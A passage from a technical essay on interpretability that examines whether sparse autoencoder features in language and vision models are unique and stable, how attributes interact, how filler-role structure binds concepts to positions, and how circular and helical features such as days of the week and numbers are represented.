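The attributes of real words are less obliging than random lists, because many are nested or mutually exclusive. Every dog is an animal, so the list for "dog and animal" is the same as the list for "dog", and the condition fails. The decomposition is then truly ambiguous, because we can rewrite it as

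$$z_{\text{animal}}w_{\text{animal}}+z_{\text{dog}}w_{\text{dog}}=(z_{\text{animal}}-z_{\text{dog}})\,w_{\text{animal}}+z_{\text{dog}}\,(w_{\text{animal}}+w_{\text{dog}})$$

The first bit on the right means "an animal other than a dog", and the dog direction now includes everything that dogs share with other animals. The fit and the number of bits are unchanged. Mutually exclusive attributes have the same problem. If no word is both a fruit and a vegetable, the bits "fruit or vegetable" and "vegetable" fit as well as "fruit" and "vegetable".

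When the condition holds, the running time of Kueng and Tropp's algorithm grows only polynomially with the size of the table, whereas that of the search by Slawski and colleagues roughly doubles with each attribute. Kueng and Tropp's algorithm also works on tables with gross errors if another method removes them first. Small errors in every entry, which any real embedding would have, appear harder to handle, and Kueng and Tropp leave them to future work.

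### When sparse codes are unique

Sparse codes allow any strength, so a word's attributes no longer have to form parallelograms with those of other words. Instead, we have to compare decompositions by their number of active directions. In the toy vocabulary measured from *man*, the royal and female directions need four non-zero coefficients: one for *king*, one for *woman* and two for *queen*. The mixed directions (1,3) and (3,−1) need five. But using the vectors of *king* and *queen* as directions also takes only four, because *woman* is *queen* minus *king*. Ruling out this dictionary requires a further constraint, such as non-negative coefficients.

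Even with a known dictionary, the codes may not be unique. If two codes with at most $k$ active directions give the same vector, the difference between the codes has at most $2k$ non-zero entries, and the dictionary sends it to zero. The codes are therefore unique if no combination of $2k$ or fewer directions cancels out. With noise, such combinations must also stay clear of zero:

$$\lVert Wv\rVert\ge\gamma\lVert v\rVert\quad\text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2k \text{ non-zero entries}$$

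Here $\gamma$ is a positive constant. This condition is the lower half of the restricted isometry property from compressed sensing. It holds whenever every cosine between two directions is below $1/(2k-1)$. For $k = 5$ active directions, the limit is 1/9, or about 0.11. Among random directions in 300 dimensions, roughly one pair in twenty exceeds that. The cosine test therefore doesn't cover a typical word embedding, although the isometry property may still hold.

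If the dictionary is also unknown, the words have to combine the directions in varied ways. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) requires that, for each direction, some inputs have only that direction in common, and that no two directions always occur together. If "bird" and "feathered" applied to exactly the same words, the data would contain only the sum of their directions. The paper also relaxes the isometry condition so that it applies only to combinations that occur in the data. Checking all possible combinations is impractical for a large dictionary.

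They also prove that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. For example, *queen* had two exact codes when the toy dictionary included the base, so two encoders could share that dictionary and reconstruct every word perfectly, even though only one of them coded *queen* as royal.

Nelson and colleagues modified the TopK autoencoder to improve its stability. One change allows negative coefficients, so two opposites can share a direction. They report that their version has lower reconstruction error and is more stable than the standard one.

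### One word fewer, twice as many words

Earlier uniqueness theorems compared dictionaries of the same size and sparsity. Peng and colleagues proved a broader result that also covers smaller dictionaries. It has three premises:

- Every vector is exactly a sum of at most $K$ directions from a dictionary of $M$, with non-negative coefficients.
- The dictionary satisfies the isometry condition above, with $k=K$.
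- Every set of $K$ directions occurs together in some inputs, with sufficiently varied strengths.

Suppose another dictionary also fits every vector exactly and satisfies the isometry condition for its own sparsity. If it has the same size and sparsity as the original, it must be the same dictionary, possibly in a different order. It can't fit every input with fewer than $K$ active directions, and if it has fewer than $M$ directions in total, it must use at least $2K$ of them for some input. For example, if the original has 2,000 directions with at most five active, any such dictionary with 1,999 must use at least ten for some input.

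Peng and colleagues explain the idea with a vocabulary game. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might save a word by inventing "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, they would then need something like "nosidewalk sidewalktree", two words instead of one. If trees and sidewalks also occur separately, a word for each is better.

Static word embeddings can't satisfy the third premise, because a vocabulary of 100,000 words can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of five directions from a dictionary of 2,000. The premise is more plausible for a model that can embed any text, although some combinations of directions may not make sense in any text. The first premise is also an idealisation, since trained dictionaries never reproduce real vectors exactly.

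Because the true number of directions is unknown, Peng and colleagues test the theory indirectly. They prove a "recovery principle" for dictionaries that are too small and fit only approximately. If the sparsity is right and no attribute is too closely tied to another, a dictionary with $m$ directions should recover the most common attributes, namely those whose frequency exceeds, by some constant factor, the total frequency of all attributes ranked below the $m$-th.

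It follows that larger autoencoders should keep many of the features found by smaller ones, autoencoders trained on different texts should share the features common in both, and large enough autoencoders should find both general attributes and their special cases. Peng and colleagues found matching features across sizes and datasets, which agrees with the first two predictions. More common features were also more likely to persist, as the principle implies. But the theorem doesn't specify how many features should match, and Peng and colleagues call its guarantee on the number of recovered attributes fairly weak.

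### Different seeds, different features

A more direct test is to train the same autoencoder twice and compare the results. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same hidden states in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They used a matching algorithm to pair each feature with a unique partner in the other autoencoder, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

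Two autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model, from different initial values shared 42% of their 32,768 features. Two trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their 131,072 features. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Iacus and Qi found that their binary codes for news stories also depended on initial values.

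Autoencoders shared a smaller proportion of their features when they were larger or had more active features per token. Longer training increased the overlap. Autoencoders with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose attribute the mismatch in features to the training objective, which has many local optima. They conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up the space rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

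These results are compatible with the theorem, because it concerns exact solutions and training may stop at a poor solution. They also fit part of the recovery principle, since the features shared by all nine runs tended to be the most frequently active ones. But the falling overlap in larger autoencoders is some evidence against the claim that increasing their size makes them more stable, although the number of shared features could still rise while their proportion falls.

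Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. A feature in one had a 75% chance, on average, of reappearing in another. They compared only decoder directions, a looser criterion than Paulo and Belrose's, and used a different model and layer. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing stable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features more often responded to surface details such as fragments of spelling.

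The unstable directions changed from run to run, but together they spanned much the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues interpret this as each run finding a different set of directions for one subspace. On this reading, it is the ambiguity of $WA$ and $A^{-1}S$ again, limited to a region where sparsity doesn't resolve it. They reproduced the effect with artificial data, where autoencoders recovered the subspace but not the individual directions. The subspace in GPT-2 is fairly large, though, with an effective dimension about 60% of the full space, compared with 80% for the stable directions.

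More training data helps only with some causes of instability. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, training on 5 million tokens gave nearly the same reconstruction quality as the reference, but only 2% of the features closely matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. The paper proves that the features converge as data grow if training approaches the best solution and that solution is unique, but adding data to an ambiguous problem does not make its solution unique.

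### Splitting and absorption

Some of the variation follows two patterns. In feature splitting, a larger autoencoder replaces a broad feature with several narrower ones. In feature absorption, a general feature stops responding to particular cases because a more specific feature covers them. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a feature for words starting with L that stays inactive for *lion*, which has its own feature.

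Absorption is the dog-and-animal ambiguity from the binary codes, but here the sparsity penalty leads to the wrong decomposition. Suppose the animal and dog directions are perpendicular and each contributes a vector of length 1. Representing *dog* with both gives a penalty of 2, while a single direction that combines them gives the same vector with a penalty of about 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower when the dog feature includes "animal" and the animal feature covers only the other animals.

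Peng and colleagues explain splitting by the number of directions the dictionary has available for a family of concepts such as pets, dogs and cats. With one direction, it learns a blend that is active for all pets. With two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and the general pet feature disappears. With three, it can learn pet, dog and cat separately. Their theory therefore predicts that lost general features will return in large enough autoencoders.

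They tested this on families of cities, species and word prefixes. On average, features matched the categories best at every level of the hierarchy in the two largest sizes. The clearest case of a feature disappearing and returning is the one for words starting with *a*. The table gives the share of words with each longer prefix for which the general feature was active:

| Autoencoder features | *ah-* | *ab-* | *ap-* | *as-* |
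|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle row, separate features had taken over most of the *ab-*, *ap-* and *as-* words. But the largest autoencoder could also use 128 active features per text, while the two smaller ones could use only 32. When Peng and colleagues raised the smaller ones' limit to 128, the dip disappeared. They suggest that too strict a sparsity limit may be the main cause of splitting, in which case choosing the right limit matters more than the autoencoder's size. More training data doesn't reliably help either. Ghosh and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on less data often had less absorption than the reference.

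The prediction that separate directions for pets and dogs will return in a larger dictionary also depends on the attributes varying in strength. If some texts are strongly about pets and weakly about dogs, and others the reverse, one combined direction can't reproduce both. But if each attribute always adds the same vector, as in a binary decomposition, the combined direction is exact for every text about dogs, and a larger dictionary gives no reason to split it.

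### Treating neighbours as unrelated

The training objective can also favour fragmented features because it does not account for how inputs relate to each other. Minimising squared error plus a sparsity penalty finds the most probable codes under an assumed noise distribution and a prior over codes. The penalty is a sum of separate terms for each input, so this prior treats the codes of different inputs as independent.

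*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* examines this assumption in vision models, which divide an image into patches and compute a vector for each. An object usually covers several neighbouring patches, so their codes should be related. The paper confirms that a patch's neighbours predict its vector better than random patches from the same image do. But shuffling the patches leaves the autoencoder's objective unchanged, so the objective doesn't favour a feature that covers an entire staircase over one that leaves gaps in it.

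The proposed remedy splits each code into a smooth part, which should resemble the codes of neighbouring patches, and a local part for edges and small objects. On artificial data with known concepts, the split improved recovery in 288 of 300 settings. On DINOv2, a vision model, the features matched labelled concepts better, but the reconstruction lost some fine detail.

A vocabulary has no such arrangement, so the remedy doesn't apply directly to static word vectors. Hidden states do come in sequences, and the paper cites work that makes the same objection to treating a text's tokens as independent.

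### The same attributes in different models

If the attributes belong to the things that models represent, different models should share them even though their vectors have different coordinates and dimensions. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose that each vector has the form

$$f(x)=A\,\big(z(x)\odot m(x)\big)+\text{noise}$$

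where $z(x)$ lists the attributes of $x$ as zeros and ones, $m(x)$ gives their strengths, and $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry. Only $z$ is the same for every model. The dictionary $A$, the strengths and the noise can differ.

Bangachev and colleagues tested this on 30 kinds of representation from language, text-embedding, image and combined image-text models. For captioned photographs, they measured how much two models agreed on each item's ten nearest neighbours. Agreement was usually higher with sparse codes than with the original vectors, especially between text and image models. The exceptions were mostly pairs of models for the same kind of data. They attribute these exceptions to similarities between the models' dictionaries that the sparse codes remove.

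Agreement about neighbours doesn't require individual features to match, since two codes can divide up the same similarities differently. Bangachev and colleagues also paired the features of different models and found correlations far above those for shuffled items. This shows that the features are related, but not how many have a close counterpart. Peng and colleagues counted matches between their two text-embedding models. Of about 131,000 features in each autoencoder, 11,000 had a match with a correlation of at least 0.7, and 27,000, only about a fifth, had one with a correlation of at least 0.5. The matches include features for mechanical bearings and trade tariffs.

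For single English words, agreement between models was higher for common words than for rare ones. The shortfall was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, as sampling error is. The pattern remained when Bangachev and colleagues compared only words that were a single token in every model, or only words of one part of speech. Rare words may therefore have the same attributes in every model but noisier vectors.

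Finding the same features in two models is weaker evidence than a uniqueness theorem would be. If *dog* always implies "animal" in the texts that both models learn from, the same sparsity penalty can merge the "dog" and "animal" directions in both models, and the merged features will match.

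## When attributes do not simply add

The uniqueness theorems and most of the methods assume that each vector is a sum of attribute directions. One misplaced word is enough to violate this assumption. Suppose *queen* moves from (2,4) to (5,5), while *man* stays at (1,1), *king* at (3,2) and *woman* at (0,3).

### One unusual word

A simple contrast measures how far the four words now are from adding up:

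$$x_{\text{man}}-x_{\text{king}}-x_{\text{woman}}+x_{\text{queen}}=(1,1)-(3,2)-(0,3)+(5,5)=(3,1)$$

The contrast is zero whenever the words form a parallelogram, as they did before. If we keep the old royal and female directions, only *queen* is wrong, and the squared error is 10. The best additive fit reduces the squared error to 2.5, but it gets every word wrong:

| Word | Vector | Best additive fit | Error |
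|---|---|---|---|
| man | (1,1) | (0.25, 0.75) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| king | (3,2) | (3.75, 2.25) | (−0.75, −0.25) |
| woman | (0,3) | (0.75, 3.25) | (−0.75, −0.25) |
| queen | (5,5) | (4.25, 4.75) | (0.75, 0.25) |

Moving *queen* also changes the directions. Royal goes from (2,1) to (3.5,1.5) and female from (−1,2) to (0.5,2.5), although *king*, *woman* and *man* haven't moved. We can't tell from the errors which word is unusual, because moving *man* by (3,1) instead of *queen* would have produced the same four errors.

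Trager, Achille and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions*, describe the general pattern. If there is a vector for every combination of some attributes, the vectors split in exactly one way into an overall mean, a part for each attribute, a part for each pair of attributes, and so on up to all of them together. For *queen*, the split is

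$$(5,5)=\underbrace{(2.25,2.75)}_{\text{mean}}+\underbrace{(1.75,0.75)}_{\text{royal}}+\underbrace{(0.25,1.25)}_{\text{female}}+\underbrace{(0.75,0.25)}_{\text{royal with female}}$$

The last part is the interaction, and it is a quarter of the contrast. The analogy holds exactly when it is zero.

### A bit for the combination

A binary decomposition can restore the exact fit with a third bit, which is on only for words that are both royal and female:

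$$x=w_0+z_{\text{royal}}w_{\text{royal}}+z_{\text{female}}w_{\text{female}}+z_{\text{royal}}z_{\text{female}}\,(3,1)$$

With the old base and directions, *queen* is now (1,1) + (2,1) + (−1,2) + (3,1) = (5,5). But the model has four vectors for four words, so it could fit *queen* exactly at any position, and the exact fit is no longer evidence for the model.

A decomposition also lists the new bit as one more direction, so someone has to notice that it is on only when the other two are. Three bits that mean "is *king*", "is *woman*" and "is *queen*", with directions (2,1), (−1,2) and (4,4), fit just as well, and the sparsity penalty is lower for them. Measured from *man*, the penalty for *queen* is 7.63 as royal plus female plus the combination, and 5.66 as a single direction. This is feature absorption again, and the code for *queen* no longer records that she is royal or female.

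With $n$ attributes there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 190 for 20 attributes and 499,500 for the 1,000 directions of a typical sparse dictionary, before counting triples. Most pairs may not interact, but each pair that does adds an entry to the code of every word with both attributes. A word with five active attributes has ten active pairs, so if all of them interact, its code grows from five entries to 15. By the bounds that Garg and colleagues derived for linear probes, three times as many active entries require roughly nine times as many dimensions.

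### When interactions vanish

The earlier explanation of additivity assumed that attributes affect a word's contexts independently. For the last layer of a language model, the implication also runs the other way. If the toy vectors belong to possible next words and $\lambda$ is the context vector, the formula for next-word probabilities that Park and colleagues used gives

$$\log\frac{P(\text{man})\,P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})\,P(\text{woman})}=\lambda\cdot(3,1)$$

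Among these four words, royalty and gender are independent in a given context exactly when this quantity is zero. It is zero for the context (1,−3). For (1,0) it is 3, so the probability of *man* times that of *queen* is about 20 times the probability of *king* times that of *woman*. Under independence, the two products would be equal. Trager and colleagues prove more generally that if attributes are independent in enough contexts to span the space, their interaction must be zero, so they are independent in every context.

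They also trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict a third number from two others. When the two inputs affected the answer independently, the vectors for pairs of inputs were roughly additive even before training. When they scrambled the pairs so that the independent factors no longer matched the two input tokens, additivity was absent at first and emerged during training. In a third version without independence, the vectors started out roughly additive but lost this additivity during training. So training can create or remove additivity to match the data. But additivity across the words of a phrase is weak evidence of learning, because an untrained transformer already has some. This may be why an untrained BERT scored so well on sentence cosines in the experiments by Guo and colleagues.

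### Green houses and baby oil

Attributes may interact in many phrases. A *hot dog* is neither hot in the usual sense nor a dog. *Olive oil* is made from olives, but *baby oil* is for babies. Guo and colleagues cite Shwartz and Dagan (2019), who tested for two such effects: drift, where a word changes its meaning inside a phrase, and implicit meaning, where the phrase conveys something that neither word expresses.

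An adjective can also have a regular effect on most nouns and a special one on a few. Trager, Perera and colleagues, in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, studied this in CLIP, a model that gives images and captions vectors in a shared space. They embedded captions for every combination of five colours and four objects and computed the best additive approximation by averaging. The vector for *green*, for example, is the average over all green objects minus the overall mean. They then used the image generator Stable Diffusion to turn vectors into pictures. With the original vector for "a photo of a green house", the word *house* affected the meaning of *green*. The additive vector was useful because it discarded this effect, so *green* simply meant the colour, as it does with most objects.

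The error from one unusual phrase spreads less in a table of this size than in the toy vocabulary. If only *green house* were displaced, by a distance $d$, the best fit would miss it by 0.6$d$, the other green objects by 0.2$d$, the other houses by 0.15$d$ and everything else by 0.05$d$. Giving *house* a low weight in the averages further reduces its influence on the green vector.

To test how much interactions matter, Trager and colleagues used CLIP to label photographs with an attribute and an object. One method compared each image with a caption for every attribute-object pair. The other used the additive approximation, which reduced the number of vectors compared with each image from 28,175 to 360 for the MIT-States collection.

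| Images | Correct pairs, full captions | Correct pairs, additive |
|---|---|---|
| MIT-States | 7.7% | 11.5% |
| UT Zappos (shoes) | 12.4% | 10.8% |

Dropping the interactions improved labelling on one collection and made it slightly worse on the other. But labelling is a lenient test, because it depends only on which label scores highest. The paper proves that the additive vectors give the same label as the full ones, however large the interactions are, if an image's most likely attribute is the same whichever object one assumes and its most likely object is the same whichever attribute one assumes.

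In 2024, Trager and colleagues measured the interactions more directly, using adjective–noun pairs in a sentence encoder. They report that the largest interactions belonged to pairs with strong contextual meanings. This suggests that interactions are concentrated in particular phrases, in which case a dictionary might need far fewer than $n(n-1)/2$ of them.

### Who bit whom

A sum of attributes has no order, so adding the word vectors for "dog bites man" gives the same result as adding those for "man bites dog." The same is true of the compounds *house dog*, which is a dog, and *dog house*, which is a house. A representation has to record which position or role each concept fills, as well as which concepts are present. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

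In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a solution called tensor product representations. Each concept, or filler, has a vector $f$, and each role has a vector $r$. Multiplying every coordinate of the filler by every coordinate of the role binds the two into a table of numbers, $f\otimes r$. The representation of the whole sentence is the sum of these tables.

For example, let *dog* be (2,0) and *man* (1,1), and let the subject role be (1,0) and the object role (1,1). The verb is the same in both sentences, so we can leave it out. The two sums are

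$$\text{dog bites man: }\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

$$\text{man bites dog: }\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&2\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the table by (1,−1) recovers the subject, because this vector has a dot product of 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. The first table gives (2,0), or *dog*, and the second gives (1,1), or *man*. This step, called unbinding, is linear, and it is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

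The representation adds vectors for bound pairs such as "dog as subject", not for the separate concepts "dog" and "subject". The additive sentence embeddings of Guo and colleagues already had this structure, because each direction represented a word in one grammatical position.

### Filler-role structure in language models

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that the hidden states of neural networks have this structure. A hidden state is usually much smaller than the table of products, so they add a matrix $W$ that compresses it and a constant vector $b$:

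$$h\approx W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b$$

Zhang and McCoy built 29,645 sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", using 77 occupations and five verbs. For each of three embedding models and three language models, they learned the $f$, $r$, $W$ and $b$ that best predicted a sentence's vector from its subject, verb and object. For the language models, they used the hidden state at the final full stop. On sentences left out of training, the predictions captured 90 to 94% of the variation in the embedding models but only 64 to 74% in the language models. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the language models do worse because they were not trained to represent a sentence in the vector at the full stop.

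A good fit shows that the vectors are approximately sums over bound pairs, but not that "actor as subject" and "actor as object" have anything in common. Because the filler vectors have at least 128 dimensions for only 82 fillers, and the role vectors have four dimensions for three roles, $W$ can map each bound pair to any vector, just as if each pair were a separate attribute.

Held-out combinations can test whether fillers are shared across roles. Zhang and McCoy removed every training sentence in which any of seven nouns was the subject or any of seven others was the object. On the embedding models, the predictions captured 95% of the variation in sentences with these combinations, compared with 97% for familiar ones. This is good evidence of shared fillers, although a model that made little use of roles would also do well on this test. Number sequences are a stricter test. Small networks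 learned to copy or reverse six numbers, and the researchers then replaced each network's own vector with the predicted one. For sequences containing a number in a position it never occupied in the data used to fit the model, the output was entirely correct 94% of the time, with 100% for the simplest networks and 82% in the worst case.

The subject is always the second word in the fixed template, so it is also unclear whether the roles are grammatical or positional. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, used sentences with varying grammar to separate the two. In seven language models, roles based on a word's position, counted from both ends of the sentence, predicted the vector at the full stop much better than grammatical roles did. The apparent role "dog as subject" may therefore be closer to "dog as second word".

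They also tested whether a language model uses the bindings. They gave it the sentence "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" and changed the role of *clever* in its hidden states from the subject's adjective to the object's. The model then behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

### Sparse features with parts

A sparse autoencoder trained on such sentences might learn separate features for "actor as subject", "actor as object" and "chef as subject". It would list them as three directions, without showing that the first two share a word and the first and third share a role. On the filler-role account, these features are compounds that can be calculated from their parts. Applying the encoder direction for "dog as subject" is equivalent to unbinding the subject and taking the dot product of the result with *dog*. In the example above, this gives 4 for "dog bites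 man" and 2 for "man bites dog".

Zhang and McCoy built whole autoencoders this way, with one feature for each of the 159 possible pairs, and compared them with trained TopK autoencoders. Feature quality is the chance that a feature is more active on a sentence containing its pair than on one without it, so guessing would score 50%. The table also gives the share of variation each method captures.

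| Model | Variation captured, on-off pairs | Variation captured, built autoencoder | Feature quality, trained | Feature quality, built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.94 | 0.93 | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.92 | 0.97 | 92.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.90 | 0.92 | 80.8% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.71 | 0.99 | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.64 | 0.98 | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.74 | 0.98 | 97.9% | 99.9% |

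The comparison of feature quality is uneven because the built autoencoders start from the correct list of pairs, while the TopK ones have to discover it. Autoencoders that also received the list during training scored 97 to 100%, so the built features are about as good as supervised ones, as the account predicts.

In the first two columns, the built autoencoder captures 98% of the variation for OLMo-2-13B, and the on-off model captures 64%. The autoencoder takes the hidden state as input and can give each pair any strength, whereas the on-off model uses only which pairs are present. About a third of the variation therefore lies in directions that the pairs can describe but depends on something other than which pairs the sentence contains, possibly interactions between the subject, verb and object.

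The same structure explains analogies between sentences. Replacing *doctor* with *lawyer* as the subject adds $W\big((f_{\text{lawyer}}-f_{\text{doctor}})\otimes r_{\text{subject}}\big)$, regardless of the rest of the sentence. In ModernBERT, the average cosine similarity between such differences was 0.89. The account doesn't predict the same difference when *lawyer* replaces *doctor* as the object, because the role vector is different.

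### Redefining the attributes

Additivity still holds formally if we treat combinations such as "dog as subject" and "royal and female" as single attributes. A tensor product representation is a sum of directions, one for each bound pair, and linear probes can recover the pairs.

McCoy and colleagues object that a language model would need an implausibly large number of concepts, one for every combination of word and position. Storage alone isn't a decisive objection, since superposition allows far more directions than dimensions. Learning is a bigger obstacle, because a model with a separate concept for each pair would have to learn "scientist as subject" from sentences with that pair, and nothing it knew about scientists as objects would help. The success with held-out pairs counts against such separate concepts. McCoy and colleagues report a similar result for this example. After fitting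 their model to sentences in which *scientist* was never the subject, they could still predict the vectors for sentences in which it was.

The more serious worry, as with the Othello labels, is that the reply makes additivity true by definition, since "is *queen*" could then count as an attribute too. Whether the redefinition is trivial depends on how many vectors it has to explain. In the toy vocabulary, one extra direction explains one word, whereas in the sentence experiment 159 pairs have to account for 29,645 sentences and could easily have failed to do so.

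Some choices of roles do fail. McCoy and colleagues trained networks to reverse lists of letters and tried to reproduce the networks' vectors with five kinds of role. Positions counted from the right or from both ends worked almost perfectly, but positions counted from the left did not. Roles defined by a letter's two neighbours did worse across all the tasks than positions counted from both ends, even though there were 729 neighbour roles and only 21 of the others. Giving every letter the same role, which amounts to adding bare concepts, failed for reversal but worked for networks that sorted letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter.

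A conjunction such as "royal and female" can be tested in the same way if it applies to more than one word. The direction (3,1) came from *queen* alone. If it is a real attribute, then *prince* minus *boy* plus *girl* should also miss *princess* by about (3,1). If it misses by some other amount, the third bit is only a correction for *queen*.

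## When a concept is not a single direction

*Royal* and *female* can interact when they combine, but even a concept on its own may not fit a single direction. The days of the week, for example, repeat in a cycle of seven. A direction with a coefficient can only record a position on a line, so it would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends even though they are adjacent.

### Days on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a two-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation makes its coordinates statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or splits it into parts that are never active together. A unit circle meets neither condition, because a point whose first coordinate is 1 must have 0 as its second, and both coordinates are nonzero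 at most points.

To find such features without labels, they grouped sparse autoencoder directions by cosine similarity and rebuilt the hidden states from one group at a time. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group placed the days of the week on a circle in calendar order, and another did the same for the months.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 such questions correctly, and 125 of 144 about months. They fitted a circle to the hidden states for the day, moved a state to another day's point on the circle, and replaced everything outside the circle with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole hidden state from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 day questions correctly, so finding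 a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

Points between two days on the circle may not represent times between those days. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts the vector towards Sunday and "very late" shifts it towards Tuesday, which suggests a continuous scale of time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similar shifts. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, whereas a change of the same size in a direction off the circle moved it by one to two hours.

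Uncertainty about the day doesn't produce vectors between the days on the circle either. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the vector stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre as the odds became more even. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. They add that days are a discrete concept, so the result may not carry over to continuous ones such as colour.

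### Numbers on a helix

A circle alone can't represent whole numbers, which repeat in some respects (the last digit) but also keep growing. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled the hidden state for a number $a$ as a line combined with four circles:

$$h(a)\approx C\,\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T=2,5,10,100\Big]^{\top}$$

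A line combined with one circle is a helix, and a line combined with several circles is called a generalised helix. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 27 and 37 share a point because they have the same last digit. The "circle" with period 2 has only two points, one for even numbers and one for odd, so evenness is still a single direction.

They tested this on sums of numbers up to 99 in three language models. They gave GPT-J one sum and replaced its hidden state for the first number with the helix's approximation of the state for another number. This raised the score for the new correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the other number's real hidden state and 6.13 for that state's nine strongest principal components, the same number of dimensions as the helix. The helix had no such effect when they fitted it to numbers in a shuffled order, so its success doesn't come merely from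 having many adjustable parameters.

The helix did worse than the principal components on three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, which suggests that the hidden states contain further structure. Addition itself requires more than adding vectors. On a circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles, and

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

The model therefore has to multiply coordinates of the two numbers, which a weighted sum cannot do. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J's middle layers combine the two helices into a helix for the answer.

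### Positions stored by size

The clearest exception to representing concepts as directions comes from much smaller, recurrent networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained networks to read up to nine random symbols and repeat them. These networks read one symbol at a time and have to keep the whole sequence in one hidden state. The smallest ones represented each symbol by a vector with the same direction at every position and used the vector's length to encode the position.

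A one-dimensional example shows how this works. Let the symbol *a* be +1 and *b* be −1, and divide the second symbol in a sequence by 10:

| Sequence | Stored number |
|---|---|
| *aa* | 1.1 |
| *ab* | 0.9 |
| *ba* | −0.9 |
| *bb* | −1.1 |

The sign gives the first symbol, but no single threshold gives the second, because the number is 1.1 or −0.9 when the second symbol is *a* and 0.9 or −1.1 when it is *b*. Subtracting the first symbol's value, 1 or −1, leaves 0.1 or −0.1, and the sign of this remainder gives the second symbol. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion, since the network removes each symbol as it outputs it.

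To test the explanation, the researchers tried to change one stored symbol without disturbing the rest. Swapping a separate linear subspace for each position worked 100% of the time in networks with 1,024 hidden units and never in those with 64. Adding the difference between two symbols, scaled for the position, worked 87% of the time in the 64-unit networks. With 30 symbols and nine positions, giving each combination its own direction would require 270 directions in 64 dimensions, whereas the onion representation needs only 30.

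The stored vectors are still sums, so additivity formally holds. But "*a* in first place" and "*a* in second place" have exactly the same direction, so a dictionary of directions can't separate them. Csordás and colleagues found that only small networks relied on this solution alone. They trained the networks to repeat symbols in order and didn't test transformers.

### Where the curves come from

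Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) give a general account of such shapes in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. They define a feature as a set of values with a distance between each pair, such as the dates of the year and the number of days between them. If each value has its own vector and the vectors change continuously with the values, they form a manifold (here, a curve or surface) with the same basic shape as the feature. For example, a timeline becomes a curve with two ends, and a yearly cycle becomes a loop.

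They also assume that for nearby values a distance $d$ apart, the cosine between the vectors falls off as $1-cd^2$ for some constant $c$. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine, so

$$\lVert u-v\rVert\approx\sqrt{2c}\,d$$

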